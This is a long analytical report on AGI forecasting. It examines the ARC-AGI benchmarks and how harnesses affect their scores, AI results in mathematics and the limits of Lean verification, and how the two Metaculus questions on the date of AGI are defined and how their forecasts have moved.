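As an example of generalization difficulty, suppose a learner sees −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but this rule mislabels the next number, −0.1, which is also "true". A learner that kept both examples and copied the label of the nearest one would have been right.

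Leaving out some weights, each task adds this much to the score:

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same task, with equal generalization difficulty. Both start with 10% of the solution, but one needs practice worth another 10% and the other needs practice worth 90%. The first system scores five times as high, because its score is divided by 0.2 rather than 1.0. More training data can raise a system's skill, but it also raises the number the score is divided by.

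This formula also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so it is no easier to calculate than Legg and Hutter's. Chollet designed the puzzles as a practical substitute. They limit experience by giving only a few examples, and they limit priors by requiring only knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as basic counting and geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals.

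### The first two versions

In an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. One possible rule, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), is to remove everything except the largest structure. In an invented puzzle with that rule, the first grid contains a large blue shape and two small red ones, and only the blue shape remains in the second. That pair fits both "keep blue" and "keep the largest shape". In the next pair, the large shape is red, the small ones are blue, and only the red one remains, which rules out "keep blue". The solver then has to draw the answer for a grid of green and yellow shapes.

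People average about 30 seconds per puzzle, but computers struggled for years. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation to run the benchmarks. Ordinary language models did badly regardless of size. In 2024 the best contest entry reached 53.5% by training further on each puzzle's examples.

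In December 2024, OpenAI showed o3-preview, an early version of its second reasoning model. ARC Prize (2025) described such systems as going from "zero to one" on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Progress was faster than forecast on Metaculus, where the question *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) had a median forecast of July 2026 and a lower quartile of June 2025, but resolved on December 20, 2024. Only four people had made forecasts, so they are weak evidence of what experts expected.

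ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but used rules that take several steps or give symbols a meaning the solver must infer. People needed about 300 seconds per puzzle. The best AI models scored about 3% in May 2025 and above 90% in July 2026.

The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that practice on similar puzzles explains part of that rise. A model can generate new puzzles, solve them, have a program check the answers, and train on the correct ones, perhaps millions of times. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given grids of digits with no mention of ARC, and its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors ARC uses for those digits. Its training data therefore probably included a lot of ARC data, though this doesn't show that it had memorized answers or that anyone had trained it on the puzzles deliberately.

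Cognizant's result is more direct evidence that practice alone can produce a high score. The company trained a tiny model from scratch on ARC data alone, using one chip for about four hours. It reports that the model solved about 76% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, so most of the skill did not carry over to the next version. This supports Aguilera Briones's objection that Chollet's benchmarks may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

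### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

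There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The foundation ignores scores on the public games because a program that only replays human moves gets 100% on them. It also made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten untrained members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished it. A typical person would not finish all the games.

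The scoring rule rewards learning from few actions. For each level, *h* is the median number of actions among people who completed it on their first encounter with the game (the higher of the two middle values if their number is even), and *a* is the number the AI took. *VISTA* (2026) gives the official scorer's formula for a completed level:

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

An unfinished level scores zero. The levels have weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on, so later levels count for more. Here is an invented game with five levels.

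| Level | Weight | People's actions (*h*) | AI's actions (*a*) | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% (capped) |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | not completed | 0% |

The game score is

(1 × 1.15 + 2 × 1.00 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.64 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 43%

although the AI finished four of the five levels. A further cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15 or 67%, so an AI can't make up for a missing level by being very quick on the others.

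Squaring the ratio makes low scores hard to interpret. A system that finished every level with three times as many actions as people would score 11%. Halving its actions would raise its score to 44%. A forecaster who reads these scores as percentages of human ability will underestimate the system at first and then overestimate its improvement.

The rule also counts only moves in the game. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, internal computation is not penalized, so an AI can consider thousands of possibilities before each move.

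### How the harness changed the score

At launch, the best model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation revised the scoring in April, which put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in first place with 0.50%.

Tests before the launch had shown that a model's score could depend heavily on the software around it. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness that let a model run code to search its record of past moves. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness's designers had worked from a few public games, so the foundation concluded that such results partly measure the designers' intelligence. It decided to give every model the same short prompt and no tools.

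OpenAI then showed that a harness could make a large difference without any game-specific help. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports the effect of two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from earlier moves, and the other, compaction, shortened a long history so that the model could keep working from it. With both settings enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had officially got past the first.

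When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on the semi-private games. On the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and used OpenAI's compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs (costs rounded to the nearest $100):

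| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

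The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as large at the same setting. Effort made a big difference on the Standard harness but hardly any on the other. This suggests that Astra did worse on the Standard harness mostly because it lost its earlier reasoning, not because it couldn't work out the games.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, or for comparing Astra with the models of March. It puts a model at a disadvantage against people, though, because the model, unlike a human player, forgets every thought after each move and starts again from written notes. The Provider Adapter harness is closer to how people play, and it contains no advice about the games. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, and it now publishes scores from both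 harnesses.

Neither score settles the argument over continual learning. Astra had to remember what it learned during a game, but the score doesn't depend on whether it remembers anything after the game ends.

### What Astra did better than people

With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and an average of 51.7% fewer per level. The baseline is the median of the players who completed the level, so on difficult levels it is a higher standard than the median person. But each game had ten players, some of whom gave up, so the baseline for a late level may depend on only a few people.

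Astra's notes give some idea of how it played. It invented a compact shorthand to record the positions of objects, the effect of each control and the order of its planned moves. In a separate test, ARC Prize also let it write code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and moving patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened. The benchmark was meant to require these activities, although the human players had neither code nor a scratch pad.

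Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that an AI able to finish a game would still need many more actions than a person. It now reports that leading models tend to either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people do.

Some researchers attribute part of the earlier failure to poor perception. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, rather than planning, determines ARC-AGI-3 scores. The foundation had argued in *ARC-AGI-3* that perception was not the obstacle, since Opus 4.6 could play well from the same input once it had the right harness. But that result shows only that perception was good enough in the games where the harness worked. If poor perception held models back in other games, the March scores understated how well they could reason.

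### Cost, time and practice

Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game. Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed, so Astra cost roughly 19 times as much as a successful person. This difference matters a great deal under an economic definition of AGI, but less under Chollet's, which is based on information rather than money. The price of a given level of AI performance also tends to fall.

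The score also doesn't account for time. The games don't change until the player moves, so Astra had unlimited time for each move. Staff prompted human testers to finish after 20 minutes, and the testers had to stop after 30. ARC Prize found that the Provider Adapter runs were 3.66 times faster than the Standard runs, but it didn't compare the speed of either with that of people. The result therefore doesn't show how Astra would handle a situation that changes while it is thinking.

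The most serious objection is that Astra may have practiced on similar games. Three of the games became public in July 2025 and the full public set in March 2026, so developers had months to train models on imitations before Astra appeared. The foundation had warned against such training and believes it happened with the first two versions of the benchmark. ARC Prize's report on Astra does not address whether OpenAI trained the model this way.

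Such practice could have taught Astra useful habits, such as trying each key once and treating the first level as a lesson, but not the rules of an unseen game. Chollet's formula would count those habits as priors and lower the score, but the benchmark counts only actions in the game. People also bring habits from other games, so a comparison without any prior practice is impossible. A better check would be to give Astra unfamiliar tasks in a completely different format and see whether it still learned as quickly as people.

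### Why a near-perfect score is not AGI

Chollet and his colleagues define AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. As with the tests of human abilities, failing a single benchmark can rule out AGI, but passing it can't confirm AGI. Taken literally, "any skill" would include cooking and driving, which no ARC benchmark tests.

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a top score would not prove AGI, and it kept that position after Astra succeeded. It gives three reasons: the games have a narrow format, their rules never involve chance, and each has a fixed goal, unlike most real-world problems. It does call Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization.

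In April 2026, when the best models scored below 1%, Chollet had already said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. A forecaster who agreed with him then should now expect AGI sooner, though how much sooner is harder to judge. The result is more informative because the games were new and Astra succeeded reliably. But all the games are of one kind, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much related practice Astra had.

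No successor has a name yet. According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), Knoop planned in March 2026 to release a version each year up to version 5, which would take the series to about 2028. Since Astra, ARC Prize has been considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Testing these would be a large change for a series that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Few of the people who tested the games could improve an AI model or invent a technology, so a system might fail the new benchmark and still learn every ordinary skill as fast as they do.

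## Mathematics from olympiad medals to open problems

One reason forecasters watch mathematics for early signals of AGI is that developers can't train a model on the solution to a problem nobody has solved, whereas they can train it on imitations of a puzzle game. Another is that anyone with enough skill, or the right software, can check a proof without trusting whoever produced it.

Mathematics is also a risky guide to AI progress in other fields because its answers are easier to check. Very few other fields have anything like a proof checker, and the skill a model gains from checkable answers may not carry over to them.

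### Olympiad gold and who expected it

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which high-school students write proofs for six problems, each worth seven points, over two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that an AI system had scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal, which about 11% of the students earned. Both systems worked within the contest's time limits and wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. They solved the first five problems and failed the sixth.

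The IMO's own coordinators marked Google DeepMind's proofs by the criteria they used for students. OpenAI had three former medalists grade its proofs, so its score is less independent, although it published the proofs for anyone to check. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had reached only the silver standard, with 28 points. People had to translate the problems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and a single problem took up to three days.

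Few forecasters had expected gold so soon. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had made a public bet on it to test their larger disagreement about whether AI would improve fairly smoothly, as Christiano expected, or in jumps, as Yudkowsky did. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also underestimated AI's progress towards IMO gold and on several other benchmarks.

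| Forecaster | Chance of IMO gold by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | at least 16% |
| Christiano | less than 8% |
| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2.3% |

Gold was about twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, so someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be right should now favor Yudkowsky by about two to one. If no AI had won gold, the same person should have moved only slightly toward Christiano, because the two men had given that outcome similar probabilities, 92% for Christiano and 84% for Yudkowsky. Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving the contest's hardest problem below 4%, and neither system solved it.

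The superforecasters did worse, with a median date of 2035 for an event that happened in 2025. They badly misjudged how hard olympiad problems are for machines, but that doesn't mean they misjudged AGI by as much. A person can revise their opinion of AI mathematics without changing their opinion of AI office work.

### Solved problems and open ones

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organization Epoch AI, goes well beyond olympiad level. Mathematicians wrote its problems, and each has an answer that a program can check. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest set, was about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

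The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. Epoch found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, and its corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. Early models may have lost points to faulty answer keys, so the true starting score was perhaps a little above 5%. OpenAI also paid for the original benchmark and had access to many of its problems. Neither the corrections nor OpenAI's involvement comes close to explaining a rise of more than 90 points.

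Yet when Epoch gave Astra 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a fixed budget, it solved two.

Someone has already solved every FrontierMath problem, so a solver knows that existing methods are enough. With an open problem, the conjecture may be false, or a proof may need a theory that doesn't exist yet. FrontierMath also grades only the final answer, so a model can get full marks by computing some small cases and spotting the pattern, without proving anything. On most Erdős problems, finding a pattern is only the start of the work.

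The list of open Erdős problems also stays hard because solved problems leave it, so any set drawn from it contains only problems that have survived every attempt so far. Most professional mathematicians would score zero on such a set, so 2 out of 68 is a much better result than it would be on an exam. The budget also matters a great deal, because OpenAI has spent vastly more on single problems than a benchmark could spend on each of 68.

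### What a Lean proof certifies

The largest claims of 2026 all rely on Lean. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes it as a programming language and proof assistant, the most popular of its kind among mathematicians. Mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs as code and build on Mathlib, a shared library of verified mathematics. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

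Lean has had bugs, but using it to check another program's work is less risky than they may suggest. Programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, and a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in the rest. The kernel also follows fixed rules, whereas an AI model can produce a plausible step that is wrong.

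If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem is true as written in the code, but the code can express the wrong theorem. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. A careless programmer might let *a*, *b* and *c* be any "natural number", which in Lean includes zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

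An expert would notice that at once, but some statements are much longer. Mathlib lacks several definitions needed for the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, so one attempt just to state it in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena had not found anyone who claimed to have checked all of these definitions carefully.

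A valid Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it supposedly translates. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², although the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for a Lean version, the chatbot used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the proof. The theorem was true, but someone who saw only that the proof passed in Lean would not have known that the written argument was wrong.

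They also show that no program can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case. Working out what an ambiguous passage means is, in a technical sense, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve.

### Navier-Stokes and 722 manuscripts

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

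OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced on September 8, 2026, that a fluid flow can break down. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the example as a vortex that shrinks and speeds up until its velocity becomes infinite, although its total energy stays finite. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid throughout. The prize's official description allows such a force, so OpenAI says the result covers two of the statements in that description.

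About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem, using a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI says the agents took 88 hours, and that GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 to write and verify the proof in Lean (quoted in Willison, 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*). If all the agents ran for the full 88 hours, their combined running time was about 100 years.

The agents may have started with a good idea of which approach would work. If so, their success is weaker evidence that they can find one themselves. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent almost a year on related problems using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. They were extending an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed for fluids under rough outside forces. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumors that someone had solved two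 of the prize problems, and Willison reports that its approach was similar. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into the company's coding tool. He says he was told that the model did not look up user data, but got no answer about training.

The Lean code supports the theorem but not OpenAI's written proof. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two diverge. For example, the paper controls a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. The Lean result is weaker and depends on a different calculation. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. People have not yet verified either proof as confidently as the later Riemann proof,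 according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which cites the BBC.

In October, OpenAI released 722 more mathematical manuscripts, fewer than half of them with Lean code. It has since retracted three, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Xena counts about 38 of the 290 theorems with code where the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, and Xena has no particular reason to expect the remaining checks to fail. But in mid-November nobody had yet run them for many of the papers, so it was not known how many of the 722 were correct.

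Even a proof that experts accept may not solve the famous problem. On October 26, OpenAI announced that a model had put Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, on a firm mathematical footing. This is half of another prize problem. OpenAI had asked five outside physicists to assess the proof, and they accepted it on November 10, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem description explicitly rules out the weak kind of existence that OpenAI proved. Lean can't settle this dispute, because it is about which theorem the prize requires.

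### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to complex values of *s*. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the other points have a real part of exactly 1/2. If so, the prime numbers fall along the number line about as evenly as they possibly could. Many theorems in number theory assume that the conjecture, or a broader version of it, is true.

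On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Early reports mentioned a 250,000-page written version, but Alpöge later said this figure was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

The next day came the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement certifying that the proof is correct. It reports four checks:

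- Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, by different programmers and in different languages, accepted the proof.

This evidence is much stronger than any for OpenAI's manuscripts. The first check was easy because nobody had to trust thousands of lines of new definitions. For the last one, the volunteers used an exported copy of the proof that could not run any code, in case the original was malicious. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log covering all 175,187 modules of the library, and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The theorems include the broader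 version for the family of Dirichlet L-functions, but not for every function to which mathematicians would like to extend it.

The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. A formal check meets none of these conditions. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute has not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize, and that its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era". Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard put his confidence in the proof at "98 or 99 percent".

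| Claim | Who has accepted it | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Navier-Stokes breakdown | Lean accepts the theorem | whether the written proof is correct |
| 722 manuscripts | varies from paper to paper | full checks for many of them; three retracted |
| Yang-Mills existence | five physicists chosen by OpenAI | whether it answers half of the prize problem; the other half |
| Riemann hypothesis | the Lean and Mathlib communities | a readable explanation; the prize |

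### Do these results show general reasoning?

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Yudkowsky calling the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the result that people had named in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The article also mentions a well-known passage in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove the hypothesis. Bostrom used the example to illustrate how a harmless goal could lead to disaster, not to predict that a proof would come shortly before AGI.

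A better argument for Yudkowsky's side comes from the mathematician Terence Tao. In March 2026 he said that mathematicians value such problems partly because they are "pretty sure" that a solution needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If Claude supplied either, few people would call that drilling. The solution also came sooner than expected. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some forecasters had expected the hypothesis to stand until 2035, and that in October Tao had suggested people and AI together might prove it by 2050.

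Alpöge's account gives both sides some support, since a gifted specialist chose the direction and the model then went further than he could follow. He started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove an analogous result in an easier setting. The method depends on calculus and breaks down for whole numbers, so Alpöge needed a replacement, which he says he found in a series of transformations. Claude calculated how many the argument required. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me" toward the end, and he admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts it did.

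Until somebody understands the proof, it is hard to say how much of the rest was invention and how much was labor. Maynard was "super excited" by it but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and noted that no human fully understands it. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the Yang-Mills problem, calls OpenAI's proof a "very important milestone". But he believes that ten people like Tadeusz Balaban, whose methods from the 1980s it builds on, would have finished this half of the problem by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable foundation for the other half and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". On that view, AI is contributing sustained work that mathematicians never put in, which is valuable but different from coming up with the idea.

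Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had used no AI and had been showing the draft to colleagues for months. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, one determined person could solve the problem without AI in 2026, and Claude's success would be less surprising than 167 years of failed attempts suggest.

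A forecaster also needs to know how often the systems fail. OpenAI's September effort covered every open Millennium problem and a few others, and the company announced a solution to one of them. Companies publicize their successes, so the 2 out of 68 on the Erdős set may be a better guide to reliability than any single success. The major results came from the same generation of models within three months of each other, so the Riemann result should change a forecast less than it would have without the Navier-Stokes result.

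None of this tests the ability to work outside mathematics. Understanding AI raises the possibility of a world where models solve the toughest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Ruth, whose definition of AGI covers any task done at a computer, would still want evidence that a model can plan one. But she might expect AGI sooner because improving AI models involves a lot of mathematical optimization, and a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may be able to help with it.

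## The two Metaculus questions on the date of AGI

Journalists and researchers who want a date for AGI often cite one of two questions on Metaculus, a site where anyone can enter a forecast and see the community median. Each question replaces AGI with four tests that a single system must pass, so people can in principle settle it without agreeing on what AGI means. On October 26, 2026, Metaculus listed both questions as open, with median forecasts of September 3, 2027 for "weakly general AI" and November 8, 2030 for "general AI".

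### The weak question

The question on weakly general AI opened in January 2020 under a grander name. The early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, simply called its subject AGI, though it admitted to setting "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than another question on the site. A copy from March 2023, Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), has the new name but the same four tests. The system must be able to:

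- pass a Turing test consistently, at the standard set for the Silver Prize in the Loebner contest, a competition for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a robust test of Winograd schemas, the common-sense pronoun puzzles
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admission exam, using only images of the pages and having had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
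- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

The system must be "unified", so a developer can't just combine four specialized programs. The system should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem, for example, or describe what it sees while it plays the game. But a developer could meet this requirement by fine-tuning one language model on all four tasks, without making the model any more general.

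The question resolves when somebody demonstrates such a system, or when its developers confidently and credibly state that it could pass. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote on it. The official date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, which could be long before the vote.

### How close existing systems are

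According to Blockchain News, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote on February 14, 2026 that AI models had met several of the criteria. *The Threshold of Weak AGI*, from gentic.news, reports that the Atari game was the only test left on his list. A 2025 essay, *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, had already described the other three tests as "long since saturated". But Mollick credited different models with passing different tests, and the question requires one system to pass them all.

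The Winograd test is the easiest requirement to count as met. Mollick credited GPT-3 with passing it, which is probably too early, since GPT-3 scored below 90% on the large WinoGrande set in OpenAI's own tests. Few people doubt that current models could pass. They may have seen some of the answers in training, but the question's terms forbid that for the SAT, not for this test.

Models that win gold medals at the olympiad can also handle the mathematics on the SAT. The obstacle is the limit on training data. Training data that covers much of the web very probably includes more than nine SAT exams, and companies rarely disclose what they train on. A strict reading of the limit could therefore exclude every leading model, however good its mathematics. Some later descriptions of the test, including *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, leave the limit out, so it may no longer apply.

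The Turing test is more open to dispute. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that it was the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. Metaculus's administrators also read it as an adversarial test, since judges in past Loebner contests had given the chatbots Winograd schemas. A judge today could more easily expose a commercial chatbot by asking how to make a chemical weapon, because it will refuse with a short lecture that few people would give. A developer could train a model to respond differently, but would need a reason to do so. Somebody would also have to organize the test, because the Loebner contest no longer runs.

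The remaining requirement is to learn the game Montezuma's Revenge, which is hard for programs that learn by trial and reward because rewards are so rare. In the first room, the player has to get past ladders, a rope and a moving skull to reach a key before scoring anything, so a program that presses buttons at random almost never gets a reward to learn from. Specialized programs have played the game well for years, but with far more practice than the 100 hours the question allows, which is about 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second. People on Metaculus expected programs to eventually need much less practice than that. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) asks about learning the game in under 30 minutes, and in November 2025 its estimate was April 2026.

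*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes an attempt to meet the Atari criterion with Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser. Operator saw too poorly to play the original game, so the author built a simpler platform game with clearer graphics. Operator worked out which objects were dangerous and how to use a poorly explained grappling tool. It then got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't see itself moving up, and finished only after the author told it to keep pressing the button. The essay concludes that Operator met the criterion "per its original intention". That is generous, since the author had simplified the game and coached Operator. The experiment suggests that Operator's main weaknesses were sight and control rather than working out what to do.

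In September 2026 Joey Krug, an investor, posted a video of GPT-6 Astra playing Montezuma's Revenge, but he doubted that the run met the detailed criteria. A convincing demonstration would have to cover all 24 rooms, use only the screen and the normal controls, and count the hours of play. Even then, people could dispute the result, because the criteria don't say whether the game may pause while the model thinks, or whether a model that has read dozens of walkthroughs has *learned* the game. The near-perfect score that ARC Prize measured on its own games is encouraging but doesn't settle the matter, because those games wait for the player to move, while Montezuma's Revenge keeps running.

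The weak question may need only one well-documented video game session to resolve, or its detailed criteria may keep it open indefinitely. The outcome depends more on how the judges interpret those criteria than on advances in AI.

### The strong question

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* opened in August 2020 and sets four harder tests. One is a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to identify the machine and can exchange pictures and audio as well as text. Another requires the system to assemble a detailed model car, given written instructions and suitable robotic hardware. The other two are benchmarks that Dan Hendrycks helped create, years before his ten-part definition of AGI. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the system must average 90% and score at least 75% in every subject. On APPS, a set of programming problems, it must solve 90%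 of the problems of job-interview difficulty on its first attempt.

A February 2025 analysis, which Longterm Wiki summarizes, found AI closest to passing the language and reasoning tests and further behind in coding and robotics. Models have since become much better at coding, so the largest remaining obstacle is probably assembling the model car. A system that did every computer task as well as a professional would be AGI by Ruth's definition, but the strong question would stay open until a robot could assemble the car.

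The strong question is easier to resolve in one respect. According to the copy of its text on Manifold, a site where users bet on each other's questions, a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can resolve it without a demonstration or a claim from the developers. In the weak question's published text, the same kind of committee only settles disputes, so there may be no way to resolve that question if nobody runs the tests.

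### How the medians have moved

In early 2020, forecasters expected weakly general AI around 2050. By July 2023, the median forecast was January 2026, according to The Decoder. It has mostly moved later since then. The table gives the medians from dated copies of both questions, and the time from each copy's date to the median date for weakly general AI.

| Date of copy | Weak question | Wait | Strong question |
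|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | January 2026 | 30 months | – |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 24 months | – |
| February 2025 | – | – | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | 22 months | – |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 months | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | – | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 24 months | – |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 months | October 2032 |
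| October 2026 | September 2027 | 10 months | November 2030 |

Some archived copies contain data older than their dates suggest. One, stored in September 2025, lists 1,516 forecasters for the weak question, but 1,674 people had already forecast by the end of August, so its median of November 2027 must come from before December 2024. The table omits such copies, but they show that December 2024 is a misleading starting point, because the median had recently fallen from late 2027 to December 2026 and then climbed back.

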